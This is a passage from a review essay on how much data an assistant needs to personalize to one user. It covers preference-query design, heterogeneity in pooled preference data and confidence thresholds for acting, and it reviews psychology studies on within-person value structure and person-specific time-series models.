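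Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, work out which questions to ask and prove that the error in a person's estimated weights is bounded by the inverse of the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the answers separate one set of weights from another. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison adds information in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one answer, and it adds more if the options differ strongly on the features in question. For options that differ equally, a question with even odds is about 25 times as informative as one whose answer the assistant could predict with 99% confidence. In a test with a language model playing the user, 60 well-chosen questions with four images each were enough to predict about 60% of its later choices, against 25% by chance. When the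 questions were random, asking fewer of them reduced accuracy.

*As you like it* (2018) similarly finds that a system can locate a new user in a known space of items with substantially fewer comparisons if it adapts later questions to earlier answers.

Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, tested chosen questions on 960 people. Participants compared pairs of responses, the system picked a final one for them, and they then compared it with the model's default response. In one task the system had 20 dinner suggestions to pick from. Among participants who followed their own tastes, the share who preferred the system's pick to the default was:

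| Basis for the pick | After 5 questions | After 10 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen questions | 79% | 86% |
| Random questions | 73% | 77% |
| No questions, random pick | 44% | 44% |

In a second task, with 40 images, chosen questions did slightly better than random ones after 20 questions (82% against 79%), but the difference was within the margin of error.

Five questions can be enough here because there were only 20 suggestions, and five yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 32 possibilities. The method also treats every answer as correct, so one wrong answer can rule out the best suggestion. If each answer is right 90% of the time, all five are right only 59% of the time. Pădurean and colleagues defend the assumption for short sessions on a single task, where people usually have clear and stable preferences. The participants got a good dinner suggestion, but the system did not learn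 what they value in life.

### What other users' answers must contain

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) examines how varied the people in the data must be for an assistant to rely on shared patterns learned from them. In Kang's model, each response has several features and each user gives every feature a weight. The developer has to learn both the features and the weights from users' choices. Suppose nobody in the data cares whether a reply keeps open the option of living near one's parents. Their choices then give no information about that feature, so the system hasn't learned how to serve a user who does care.

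Kang proves that if the users' weights cover every direction in which a mistake could change the best response, a simple learner's total loss from imperfect responses stays below a fixed ceiling however long it runs. If they don't, the loss of any learner in a broad class keeps growing with the logarithm of time. The proof assumes that each user's best response leads the runner-up by a fixed margin. Even with a ceiling on the loss, learning can be slow. In Kang's simulation with ten users, the loss levelled off within 200,000 rounds, or 20,000 choices per user.

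The data also have to show which answers came from the same person. If 73% of replies are cautious, two strangers will disagree 39% of the time (2 × 0.73 × 0.27). Someone who answers twice will never contradict herself if everyone has a fixed preference, but will do so 39% of the time if everyone has the same 73% chance of replying cautiously each time. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that the gap between how often strangers disagree and how often people contradict themselves measures lasting disagreement. If people can't answer "neither", the data can also hide those who want neither option.

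From this they build a rule for each question. If many people want neither option, the system should ask the user. Otherwise, it should personalize if lasting disagreement is high and treat the disagreement as noise if it is low. For a single question, their guarantee requires about 15,000 repeated pairs of answers and 61,000 anonymous ones, at 95% confidence and with a margin of 0.1 around the thresholds. But in their simulations, 512 anonymous answers and at most 64 of each other kind were enough. Either way, the answers can come from many people, so the developer has to collect them only once, rather than from each new user.

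One comparison per user can also be too little to find the default with the highest average benefit. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) proves this using a small minority with intense preferences. In a numerical version of that case, just under 20% of users get a benefit of 1 from reply A and nothing from any other reply. The rest get 0.1 from every reply except A, which gives them nothing. If choices follow a Bradley-Terry model in which a lead of 1 wins 99% of the time, a lead of 0.1 wins 62% of the time. A then wins half of its comparisons, because the minority almost always chooses it and the other users, who only slightly prefer the alternatives, often choose it by chance. Comparisons between the other replies also split evenly. With one answer per user, the data therefore look like coin flips however many users there are, although A's average benefit is 0.20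 and that of every other reply is 0.08.

If each user compares the same pair twice, 62% give the same answer both times when A is in the pair, and 50% do when it isn't. This difference makes A stand out, but the percentages would be the same if a minority hated A intensely and everyone else mildly liked it. A third answer distinguishes the two cases. About 24% of users choose A all three times and 19% reject it all three times, and these percentages would be reversed if the minority hated it.

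Aiyer and Shao show how this generalises. With d repeated answers per user, the data determine only the first d moments of the distribution of choice probabilities (mean, spread, skew and so on), and comparing options with closer average benefits can depend on higher moments. The number of repeats needed grows with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average benefit between two options. A gap ten times smaller requires only a fixed number of extra repeats, whereas a naive method that estimates each user's benefit and averages the results can need a hundred times as many repeats. One of their algorithms draws the number of repeats at random, usually very few and occasionally many. In their experiments on artificial data, it used an average of between 1 and 2.24 repeats.

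Even two answers per person help if developers know that both came from the same person. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use such pairs to estimate how much users differ and to correct a pooled model part of the way towards the true average. They show that standard estimation methods cannot make this correction from anonymous answers. Developers can also set different defaults for different groups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines whether assistants that see a user's settings and memory can give each of many overlapping groups as good a guarantee as the whole population gets.

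All of this concerns averages. With two or three answers from each of many users, a developer can build a good default but still know very little about any one user.

### How sure to be before acting

The assistant can mix its estimate of the user with the population mean, but it can't half-send an acceptance. For actions like that it needs a threshold. Suppose that acting on the person-specific model gains G over the default if the model is right and loses L if it is wrong. If P is the probability that it is right, the expected gain is P × G − (1 − P) × L, which is positive only if

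P > L / (L + G)

In a low-stakes case, the assistant considers opening the draft with an eager sentence. If she is eager, this saves her two minutes of writing, and if she isn't, she loses one minute deleting it. The threshold is 1/(1 + 2), or 33%, so the assistant should write the sentence even if it thinks there is only a 40% chance she is eager. In a high-stakes case, it considers sending the acceptance without asking her. If she wants the job, she saves a little time. If she doesn't, she may have to break a promise to an employer or uproot her family. If that harm is 99 times as large as the benefit of the time saved, the threshold is 99%.

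Suppose that 27% of users would want to accept such an offer, and that these users put career first in 80% of conflicts like the three on record, while other users do so in 40%. Each career-first episode then doubles the odds that she is one of the 27%. One episode raises the probability from 27% to 43%, which is enough for the eager sentence. Three raise it to 75%. Passing 99% takes nine independent episodes, all of them career-first.

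The threshold works only if the assistant's probabilities are well calibrated. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) suggests they can be, even with little data. It estimates a range for each of a user's trade-offs. In simulations that matched its assumptions, ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. But the ranges narrowed little between 10 and 25 comparisons, so an assistant can be well calibrated and still too uncertain to act.

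More episodes of the same kind may never be enough. Suppose there is a 5% chance that her choices about conferences and holidays have no bearing on a move abroad, in which case the assistant can rely only on the base rate of 27%. However many such episodes it collects, the probability cannot rise above 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.27, or about 96%, which is too low for it to send the acceptance on that evidence alone.

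Asking her about this offer avoids the problem. By the same arithmetic, asking is better than acting if the question burdens her less than the expected loss from a mistake, (1 − P) × L. After three episodes, the expected loss from an unwanted eager sentence is 15 seconds, so a question that takes her longer than that isn't worth asking. For the acceptance, the expected loss is about 25 times what she would gain from having it sent without being asked.

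## Repeated-measurement studies of values and beliefs within persons

An assistant can rely on a within-person correlation from studies of other people only if the correlation varies little from one person to the next. To find out whether it does, researchers have to measure the same people many times. The best-known comparison of this kind covers moods and symptoms, and there is less evidence on values.

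### How much individuals' correlations differ

In *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018) reanalysed six datasets with dozens or hundreds of measurements per person. In one dataset, 78 people rated their feelings on their phones four times a day for 30 days, and 43 of them had an anxiety or depressive disorder.

Two ratings, such as depressed mood and worry, can be correlated across occasions for each person or across people on each occasion. The team tried to use about as many occasions as people, so in the phone study it compared 78 correlations of each kind. The main exception was a Dutch diary study, which had 535 people but only 85 occasions, with 58 people on each.

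The table gives five of the nine comparisons. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the correlations.

| Pair of ratings | Mean correlation across people | Mean correlation within a person | Spread over occasions | Spread over persons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and worry (phone study) | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Fear and avoidance (phone study) | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Positive and negative mood (people with personality disorders) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
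| Positive and negative mood (people with depression) | −0.26 | −0.33 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Low-arousal positive and negative mood (Dutch volunteers) | −0.66 | −0.46 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

The average correlation within a person matched the average correlation across people in four of the nine comparisons, all of them between positive and negative mood, and was weaker in the other five. The team also compared the average ratings, which agreed for 14 of 15 variables. This agreement is almost automatic, because adding up a table by rows or by columns gives the same total.

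Fisher and colleagues were most worried about how much correlations varied between individuals. Individual correlations varied 2.09 to 4 times as much from person to person as group correlations did from occasion to occasion, and 2.84 times as much on average. If the ratio is three, a range that holds 99.7% of the group correlations holds only 68% of the individual ones. They call even this best case "quite alarming".

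Hamaker and Ryan objected in a 2019 letter whose title gives the argument: *A squared standard error is not a measure of individual differences*. Each row's correlation is an estimate from a sample of people, and it moves from row to row largely by chance. The usual formula for the size of that movement is

standard error = (1 − r²) / √(n − 1)

For fear and avoidance, with r = 0.46 and n = 78, the formula gives 0.09, close to the observed 0.11. It is only approximate here because every row contains the same people. But if the movement is mostly chance, a study of 7,800 people would have cut it to about a tenth of its size and raised the ratio for fear and avoidance from 2 to about 20, without any change in how the people differed from one another.

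Sample size also explains much of why the spread of the ratings themselves was 3.8 to 13.2 times larger on the individual side. Averaging over 83 people shrinks a spread by a factor of about √83 ≈ 9.1, and the two ratios in the sample with 83 people were 9.1 and 9.3.

Fisher, Jeronimus and Medaglia (2019) call the group figure "within-sample temporal instability" in the subtitle of *Reply to Hamaker and Ryan*. The name is reasonable, but the figure still doesn't measure how much people differ.

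The ratio should therefore be set aside, but the last column of the table doesn't depend on it. Some of the spread in that column is also due to chance, since each person in the phone study supplied only about 130 ratings. Subtracting the chance spread that the formula predicts for 130 independent ratings lowers the spread for fear and avoidance from 0.23 to about 0.21. Removing the carry-over from one occasion to the next also made little difference, except in the heart-rate data. The differences between people are therefore real, and if the correlations between fear and avoidance follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.23, about one person in seven has no positive link between the two. Individual correlations between depressed mood and worry ranged from −0.11 to 0.89.

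For the people with personality disorders, the average correlation of 0.05 is close to the 0.01 across people. But by the same calculation, the correlation would be negative for about four in ten of them and positive for the rest.

### The value circle in one person's ratings

Many of these people were psychiatric patients, and nobody asked them about their values. Borg, Bardi and Schwartz tested whether Schwartz's circle of values describes individuals or appears only when researchers compare many people, which is closer to what an assistant needs to know.

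The analysis used an unfolding model, which places people and values as points on one map. The more important a value is to a person, the closer the two points should be. A computer moves the points until the distances match the ratings as well as possible, and the remaining mismatch is called Stress. The procedure does not require the values to form a circle.

*Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (Borg and Bardi, 2016) describes five samples: 327 British psychology students, 69 other students in Britain, a representative sample of 2,261 British residents, 151 American adults and 75 students in Iran. Across the samples, participants completed three questionnaires, one translated into Farsi. The values formed a circle in all five samples, largely in the order that Schwartz's theory predicts, and the model represented most individuals well.

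A little geometry shows what this implies about one person. Put the values on a circle of radius 1, and put a person at distance ρ from the centre. Her distance from a value that lies at an angle θ from her own direction is

d = √(1 + ρ² − 2ρ cos θ)

If ρ is 0.5, she is 0.5 from the value in her direction, 1.12 from a value a quarter of the way round the circle and 1.5 from the value on the opposite side. Her ratings should therefore fall steadily from her favourite value to its opposite, then rise again over the rest of the circle. Her direction and ρ together describe which values she favours and how strongly she favours them.

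This model poorly represents people whose ratings have more than one peak. Suppose the user with the job offer puts both achievement and benevolence far above everything else. The two values lie on opposite sides of the circle, so no point on the map is close to both. The best-fitting point is near the centre, where the model would describe her as caring about all ten values about equally. Careless answers also fit badly, so a poor fit doesn't by itself identify someone with unusual values.

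A good fit can also be uninformative. Someone who gives every value the same rating sits at the centre of the circle and fits perfectly, but has no priorities. Borg and Bardi point out a related problem with how researchers turn ratings into distances. Researchers subtract each rating from a constant, normally the top of the scale. A larger constant makes all the distances more alike, so people cluster in the middle of the circle. With a large enough constant, Stress falls to zero for any ratings.

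"Within persons" also has a narrow meaning in this research. Each participant filled in one questionnaire, so the study shows how a person's ten ratings relate to each other on one day. It doesn't show whether benevolence becomes less important to that person when achievement becomes more important.

### How centring creates conflict

Some people rate nearly every value as more important than other people do. Researchers usually remove this difference by centring the ratings, which means subtracting a person's average across all ten values from each of that person's ratings. Borg, Bardi and Schwartz used centred ratings throughout.

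Centring has a side effect. Each person's ten centred ratings add up to zero, so their sum doesn't vary from person to person. The variance of a sum is the sum of the ten variances plus the covariances, with each of the 45 pairs counted twice. If every value has the same variance v and the average correlation is r̄, then

10v + 90 r̄ v = 0, so r̄ = −1/9 ≈ −0.11

With k values, the average correlation after centring is −1/(k − 1), which is −0.125 for nine values and about −0.06 for 19. Ranking ten values has the same effect as centring, because the ranks always add up to 55. Even ten columns of random numbers would show an average correlation of −0.11 after centring, and a researcher who overlooked this might conclude that the values were in conflict.

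The effect on real data can be large. In a European survey of 54,673 adults that Borg and Bardi also analysed, 98% of the correlations between values were positive before centring. They averaged 0.27 and ranged from −0.04 to 0.57. If all ten values had equal variances and the same average correlation with the others, centring would change a correlation r into (r − 0.343)/0.657:

| Correlation in raw ratings | Correlation after centring |
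|---|---|
| 0.57 | 0.35 |
| 0.27 | −0.11 |
| −0.04 | −0.58 |

Two values that are practically unrelated in the raw ratings would come out as strong opposites.

But centring can't produce the circle. If people rated all ten values independently and with equal variances, centring would give every pair the same correlation of −0.11, and neighbours on the circle would be no closer than opposites. Borg and Bardi also recovered the circle from raw ratings, although it appeared only on a three-dimensional map and not on a two-dimensional one. Among the 69 students, the circle lay almost entirely in a plane, and the positions of the values closely matched those from centred ratings (a correlation of 0.96). A person's distance from the plane mostly reflected how highly they rated values in general. The order of the values is therefore a real finding, but the strength of the opposition between them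 depends partly on how researchers prepare the data.

Which version an assistant should use depends on what the average rating means. Schwartz argues that behaviour follows from trade-offs between values, so researchers should measure relative importance and correct for how people use the scale. Borg and Bardi reply that the average may contain real information, because people with high averages may be more guided by values in general. In the European survey, people's average rating correlated at 0.22 with having a sense of direction in life and at 0.24 with feeling positive about themselves. The correlation between self-direction and a sense of direction fell from 0.23 to 0.11 after centring. But people who rate everything highly might also describe themselves favourably, so these correlations don't show whether the average reflects people's values or just how they use the scale.

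Raw and centred ratings are both useful. Someone who rates achievement 6 and benevolence 5 has the same gap as someone who rates them 3 and 2, and the assistant needs that gap to guess which value each person would put first. But the first person may find the job offer agonising while the second may not care much either way, and centred ratings can hide that difference.

Centring can also mislead an assistant that follows one user over time. Suppose her rating of achievement rises from 4 to 6 after a promotion, and her other nine ratings stay the same. Her average across the ten values rises by 0.2, so each of the other nine centred ratings falls by 0.2. The assistant would record that family has become less important to her, although her answer about family hasn't changed. Storing her values as shares of 100% causes the same problem. The earlier calculations of within-person correlations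 avoid it by subtracting each value's own average over time, so a change in one value doesn't alter the others.

### Values from moment to moment

Experience sampling comes closer to testing what happens to one value when another becomes more pressing. In *Testing the Circular Structure and Importance Hierarchy of Value States*, 374 people reported on 13,873 acts, or about 37 each out of a possible 49. Their value states formed the circular structure only for acts they had freely chosen.

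The study also found that the order of the values differed substantially between value states and value traits. The paper takes this as a sign that momentary importance depends more on the situation than on a person's general priorities. That may well be right, but a difference in order is weak evidence for it. People might rate pleasure low as a guiding principle and high in their value states because eating and resting take up much of an ordinary day. If everyone did so to the same degree on every occasion, the two orders would differ even though nobody's value states varied.

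A more direct measure is the share of variance in value states that lies within persons. If that share is half, 37 independent reports measure a person's average state during the week with a reliability of 0.97. If it is nine-tenths, the reliability is still 0.80. A week of reports can therefore give a decent estimate of how important each value usually was to someone that week, even if their answers vary a lot.

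Estimating how her values move together takes much more data. With 37 independent reports, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.17, regardless of how much of the variance is within persons. A true correlation of −0.2 between achievement and benevolence could easily come out as −0.5 or +0.1. Halving the standard error would take four weeks of reports instead of one. The study measured nine values, which make 36 pairs. Even if no two values were correlated in a given person, about two pairs would look significant at the 5% level. The circle in value states therefore comes from pooling many people's reports, and one participant's week could neither confirm it nor rule it out for that participant.

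Behaviour also reveals some values better than others. Skimina and colleagues cite earlier research by Bardi and Schwartz in which stimulation, tradition and hedonism were more strongly linked to behaviour than benevolence, security, achievement and conformity were. Those links come from comparing people with one another, but they still suggest that an assistant should be cautious when inferring achievement and benevolence from what a user does.

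Skimina's team later ran a three-wave study that separates four structures, because both value traits and value states can vary between persons or within them. The four structures answer different questions:

| | Between persons | Within one person |
|---|---|---|
| Value traits | Do people who generally prize achievement more than others prize benevolence less? | When her general priorities shift, which values rise together? |
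| Value states | Do people whose activities usually serve achievement have activities that serve benevolence less? | When achievement matters more than usual in what she is doing, does benevolence matter less? |

Schwartz's theory makes its clearest prediction about the last cell. It rules out serving opposing values in a single act, so a person who rates both achievement and benevolence highly can work all day and look after her parents in the evening without contradicting the theory.

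The answer within one person also depends on the length of time each measurement covers. Hamaker and Hoekstra (2025) make this point about correlations in general in *Intra-individual versus inter-individual correlation*. Questions about the past 15 minutes will probably show a conflict between achievement and benevolence in this person, because she does one thing at a time. Questions about the whole day might show the reverse, because on days when she has slept well she may get more done at work and have more patience with her parents. Adolf and Fried likewise warn that researchers who don't separate effects within days from effects between days will misdescribe both. Her employer's offer concerns the next several years, and neither kind of question covers a period that long.

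### Political beliefs

Political attitudes look less uniform. In *Between-person methods provide limited insight about within-person belief systems* (2022), Brandt and Morgan used Dutch and US panels, which interview the same people repeatedly. They concluded that comparing different people reveals little about how beliefs are related within an individual.

For example, suppose one party wants lower taxes and less immigration, and its rival wants the opposite. If voters follow their party, the two attitudes will be strongly correlated across voters. But a voter who changes her mind about immigration after getting to know a refugee family has no reason to change her mind about taxes.

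Panels, however, cannot show how two attitudes are connected in someone who gives the same answers every year. A change in one attitude could well change the other, but her within-person correlation cannot be calculated because nothing varied. Yearly interviews also accumulate slowly. With ten of them, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.33, so individuals would appear to differ widely even if they were all alike. A weak match between the group and an individual can therefore reflect a real difference, stable attitudes or too few interviews.

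Newer work tries to avoid the wait for repeated measurements by asking people directly how their beliefs relate. In *Measuring the belief system of a person* (2022), Brandt has people judge how similar pairs of political positions are, and builds a separate network of beliefs for each person from the answers. Ten positions make 45 pairs, which someone can judge in one sitting. The method describes one individual without using data from anyone else. But it records which beliefs a person thinks belong together, and people may be wrong about which of their beliefs would change together.

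### Why values look more uniform

Part of the contrast between values and political attitudes is probably real. Values are abstract goals, and some conflicts between them are inherent. In any country, an evening spent working toward a promotion can't be spent with family. But whether opposition to immigration goes with support for lower taxes varies with a country's parties and how closely a voter follows them.

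Researchers also tested values and political attitudes differently. Borg, Bardi and Schwartz let each person have any position on the map and tested only whether everyone could share the same arrangement of values. Two people with opposite priorities can both fit that arrangement perfectly. Brandt and Morgan compared associations across people with associations within individuals over time, which is a harder test to pass. Centring also adds some opposition between values, and attitude researchers don't usually centre their data in this way. A fair comparison would fit an unfolding model to political attitudes and track uncentred value ratings in the same people for months. Until someone does both, we can't say with confidence how much of the greater uniformity comes from values themselves and how much from the methods.

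### What a good average fit leaves open about one person

A map that fits a sample well can still be badly wrong about some of the people on it. The three-dimensional map of the 69 students had a Stress of 0.137, which roughly means that the mismatches were 14% as large as the distances. If the distances are around two points on the six-point scale, the typical mismatch is only 0.27 points. But the Stress would be the same if nine students in ten fitted perfectly and the tenth was off by 0.87 points on a typical value.

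An assistant that wanted to rely on the circle for a particular user would therefore have to check whether it fits her. It doesn't need all ten ratings to start. For someone not too far from the centre of the map, the rating of a value at angle θ is approximately

rating = m + a cos θ + b sin θ

where m is her average rating, and a and b fix her direction and how strong her priorities are. Three ratings are enough to calculate these three numbers, and the fourth is the first one that can test them.

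Suppose the ten values are evenly spaced around the circle, so that achievement and benevolence are exact opposites. The user rates achievement 6 and rates self-direction and conformity 4 each. Those two values are equally far from achievement, on either side of it. The formula then predicts that she will rate benevolence about 3. If the assistant asks and she answers 3, the circle has correctly predicted one of her ratings, and the assistant has a little more reason to trust it about the six values it hasn't asked about. If she answers 6, the circle is wrong about the two values that matter most for the job offer.

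## How much data person-specific models have needed in psychology

Schwartz's circle describes how a user's ratings fit together on one day. An assistant may also need to know how her priorities change, for example whether a week of deadlines makes her keener to work or to see her family. Psychologists have fitted models of change over time to individual people, many of them patients who rated their moods and symptoms several times a day. None of the studies below measured values, but they show how long a record a person-specific model needs and how often researchers have had to work with less.

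### Predicting each occasion from the last

The usual choice is a first-order vector autoregressive model, or VAR(1). It predicts each of a person's ratings from all of that person's ratings on the previous occasion. In the notation of *Clustering Vector Autoregressive Models*,

y_t = c + Φ y_{t−1} + u_t

Here y_t is the list of ratings at occasion t, y_{t−1} is the list from the occasion before, and c holds one constant per rating. Φ is a table of lagged effects, one for every combination of an earlier rating and a later one. u_t is the part of the current ratings that the previous ratings don't predict. The model assumes equal intervals between occasions.

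Suppose an assistant tracks only achievement and benevolence, and measures both from the user's usual levels, so that c drops out. Her lagged effects might be:

| | From earlier achievement | From earlier benevolence |
|---|---|---|
| To later achievement | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| To later benevolence | −0.2 | 0.3 |

If achievement was two points above its usual level this morning and benevolence was at its own, the model predicts that this afternoon achievement will be one point above usual and benevolence 0.4 points below.

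Two values have four lagged effects, ten have 100, and the longer list of 19 has 361. A full model of ten values also includes ten constants and 55 variances and covariances for u_t, which brings the total to 165 numbers, compared with only ten for her average priorities.

Each value's equation has 11 unknowns (a constant and ten lagged effects). With 11 usable occasions, that equation would fit her record perfectly even if she had answered at random. This is an extreme case of overfitting, in which a model is fitted to chance variation in one record as if it reflected lasting features of the person.

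Even a single lagged effect also takes more data to estimate than an average. In an earlier example, 21 independent readings were enough to measure a person's average with a reliability of 0.9. If the ratings are standardised and uncorrelated, it takes about (2.8/0.2)² = 196 occasions to have an 80% chance of detecting a lagged effect of 0.2, and 784 to have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.1.

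### What simulations found

Nobody knows a real person's true lagged effects, so researchers test their methods on simulated people whose effects they chose. Researchers were fairly optimistic before the larger simulations. *Self-monitoring and personalized feedback based on the experiencing sampling method*, the protocol of a depression trial, cited earlier work suggesting that 60 to 90 measurements were enough to identify effects between variables reliably.

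Mansueto and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the feasibility of idiographic network models*, found that models based on 75 or 100 measurement occasions, about what a clinic can collect, missed many of the true effects. The models could recover the overall structure of a person's network of effects but not the whole network, and lagged effects were especially difficult to detect. They recommend using around six variables with records of this length. They also found that standard methods work well when answers are missing at random, so researchers can leave out some questions on each occasion to reduce the burden on the participant.

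Even six variables may be too many for a short record. Dablander, Ryan and Haslbeck (2020), in *Choosing between AR(1) and VAR(1) models in typical psychological applications*, compared the full model, which predicts each variable from the previous values of all the variables, with a simpler one that uses only the variable's own previous value. They generated 7,400 sets of effects for six variables, based on real data, and simulated 100 records from each. The simpler model wrongly set every effect of one variable on another to zero, but its estimates were still closer to the truth on short records. The full model became more accurate only at a median of 89 observations.

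The crossover came sooner when the effects between variables were large, and much later when they were small. But a researcher with one person's record doesn't know how large the effects are. An assistant has the same problem with a population model. It may know that the model is wrong about a user and still do better by relying on it for now.

Short records can also make identical people look different. *Heterogeneity in Individual Network Analysis* illustrates this with people who share one true network of ten links. If a method detects each link half the time, which is realistic for 50 occasions, any two people's estimated networks will share only a quarter of the ten links on average (0.5 × 0.5). The chance that they match exactly is below 0.1%.

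The paper then simulated people with identical networks. In one example with 50 occasions, the true share of possible connections with lagged effects was 14% for all three people, but the method found 44% in one, none in another and 32% in the third. With 400 occasions, their estimated networks of same-moment links looked much alike, but the share of lagged connections found still ranged from 37% to 63%. An assistant that compared two users' estimated dynamics could easily find differences that don't exist.

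### Detecting an effect and predicting new data

Researchers usually use a power analysis to decide how long a record needs to be. They choose plausible effects, simulate many records and count how often a statistical test detects the effect of interest. The record is long enough when the test detects it in, say, 80% of the simulations.

This works for a question about one effect, such as whether a stressful day lowers a person's mood the next day. It gives no single answer for a whole model, because strong effects need fewer occasions than weak ones. A model can also contain one effect that the test reliably detects and 99 badly estimated ones that make its predictions inaccurate.

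In *Sample size planning using Predictive Accuracy Analysis*, Revol, Lafit and Ceulemans (2023) therefore test the model as a whole. They fit it to many simulated records of the same length, then use each fitted model to predict a very long new record from the same simulated person. Even the true model would make errors, because it can't predict the random term u_t, so they draw a boundary that contains 95% of the true model's errors. A fitted model passes if at least 94% of its errors fall inside that boundary. The records were long enough if at least 80% of the fitted models pass.

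For a rough idea of the numbers, suppose that k ratings on the previous occasion truly explain a share R² of the variation in one rating now. In ordinary regression with normally distributed predictors and independent observations, the fitted equation predicts new data better than the person's own average only after about

n = k/R² + 2

observations. If R² is 10%, the break-even point is 32 occasions for three ratings, 62 for six and 102 for ten. Below it, a person-specific model of change does worse than assuming that the person will be at their usual level.

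In *Meeting the Bare Minimum*, Zhang, Revol and colleagues (2025) applied both kinds of analysis to published work. The clinical studies they reviewed used between 5 and 21 variables, with a median of 9, and the records were often too short for networks of that size.

One of their two test cases was "Miss A", a patient who rated five symptoms of psychosis up to ten times a day, four days a week, for a year. The original study had fitted separate networks to three periods:

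| Period | Complete answers | Usable for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 662 | 353 |
| Impending relapse | 158 | 86 |
| Full relapse | 119 | 63 |

Nearly half of the answers were unusable because the model needs a recent previous answer for each one, and the first answer of each morning has none. The stable network passed the predictive test comfortably, but both relapse networks were at considerable risk of overfitting. The original study had concluded that Miss A's symptoms were more strongly connected during relapses, but some of that difference may be noise. Waiting for more data would not have easily solved the problem, because a relapse ends or the doctors change the treatment.

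The second case was a woman with depression who received 70 prompts in two weeks about seven moods and symptoms, 47 of them usable. Her network came from a method that removes weak effects to limit overfitting. Even so, when Zhang and colleagues simulated new records of the same length, only 42% of the fitted networks were accurate enough, against a target of 80%. Outsiders can't repeat such checks on most studies of single-person networks, since *A Systematic Scoping Review* (2025) found that fewer than half shared their data.

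Collecting 100 usable occasions also takes more than 100 prompts. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a researcher sends five prompts a day and the participant answers 80% of them. One prompt in five is unusable because of the overnight gap, and up to 40% of the rest are missing either their own answer or the one before it, so the researcher should plan for about 208 prompts over six weeks. A longer study gives more data, but the person's dynamics are more likely to change before it ends.

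Other people's data can make up for part of the shortage, as with shrinkage. *A Systematic Study into the Factors that Affect the Predictive Accuracy* (Lafit, Meers and Ceulemans, 2021) found in simulations that pooling data across people prevented overfitting. When groups of people shared similar dynamics, models that pooled data but allowed for individual differences predicted better than separate models for each person. The method in *Modeling qualitative between-person heterogeneity in time series* sorts people into such groups. It gave acceptable estimates with 50 people and 50 usable occasions each, and more people partly compensated for fewer occasions. But it still needs enough data on each person to identify their group.

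### How much comes from a person's own average

Person-specific models often do better in comparisons on real people, but a model can do better just by learning that someone is usually cheerful or usually sad, without learning anything about what changes that person's mood.

Balliu, Douglas and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized mood prediction from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones*, followed 183 students with symptoms of depression for up to 40 weeks. Their phones recorded movement, calls, texts and screen use. The team trained models on the first 70% of each student's record and predicted depression scores in the remaining 30%. For 143 students with enough test data, they counted how many each kind of model predicted significantly:

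| Model | Students predicted significantly | Variance explained across all scores |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled model | 58.7% | under 5% |
| Pooled model plus each student's own baseline | 65.7% | 30–46% |
| Separate model for each student | 79.0% | 37–66% |

The baselines account for about a third of the gain in the first column and most of it in the second. When everyone's scores are pooled, a model scores better if it captures which students are generally more depressed. The remaining gain suggests that the same behaviour related to depression differently in different students. For instance, visiting a greater variety of places went with worse depression in some students and milder depression in others.

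The percentages probably make prediction look easier than it was. Students completed a median of only 13 depression assessments, so the team drew smooth curves between them to obtain daily scores. Two smooth curves can match for weeks by chance, and the team counted a student as predicted if the model succeeded on any of several versions of the curve. The ranking of the models is more trustworthy, because separate models also did better when the team used only the original assessments.

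Phanord, Ruzic and colleagues (2026) found a smaller role for personal dynamics in *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults*. They asked 24 students about their mood and stress once a day for up to a year and recorded their behaviour by phone. After cleaning, the data covered 2,786 days, or about 116 per student. The table gives the range of variance explained across five ratings, such as happiness and stress. A negative figure means that guessing the average would have been more accurate.

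| What the model used | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Phone data, pooled | 14% to 38% |
| Only who the student was | 17% to 50% |
| Phone data and who the student was | 18% to 50% |
| Phone data, pooled, tested on new students | −11% to 1% |
| Phone data, separate model for each student | −16% to −6% |

Almost all the predictive accuracy came from knowing who the student was, and phone data added almost nothing. The pooled model seemed to find general links between behaviour and mood, but they did not hold for students outside its training data. Its predictions may have partly relied on identifying students from their phone habits.

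The separate models had the smallest errors when the team combined everyone's predictions, because each had learned one student's usual mood. But within a student, they did worse than guessing that student's average. Each model used 21 phone measures and trained on only half of the student's days, about 58 on average. By the rough formula above, a model using 21 measures that truly explained 10% of the variation would need 212 days to predict as well as the student's average. The formula doesn't strictly apply to the decision-tree models in this study, but it shows roughly how short of data they were.

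### When other kinds of personal evidence helped

Person-specific models did better in a study with more observations and only one predictor. In *Capturing naturalistic thoughts using a precision experience sampling idiographic approach*, Kam, Jothiraj and colleagues (2026) let people do whatever they liked on a computer and interrupted them about every two minutes to ask what they were thinking. Seven people answered 245 times each over seven sessions, and another 49 answered 35 times each in one session. The models used only what people were doing to predict nine features of their thoughts, such as whether they were off task.

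Models trained on a person's own answers scored 0.21 to 0.38 in the group with 245 answers and 0.00 to 0.05 in the group with 35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the seven people with long records, their own data also predicted every feature better than group data did, except how much they were thinking about themselves. Individual scores varied widely around the average, ranging from 0.07 to 0.75 for off-task thought.

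Two details of the method favoured the long records. First, the models compared each moment with the 25 most similar ones, but they trained on only two-thirds of a person's answers, which is 23 for someone who gave 35. The team added artificial data, which can't replace real answers. Second, the team split the answers at random, so a model could train on one moment of a session and be tested on another from the same session. If someone played games only on a day when she was distracted, "playing games" would predict distraction that day but not necessarily the next week. Testing on whole sessions that the model had not seen would be closer to what an assistant faces.

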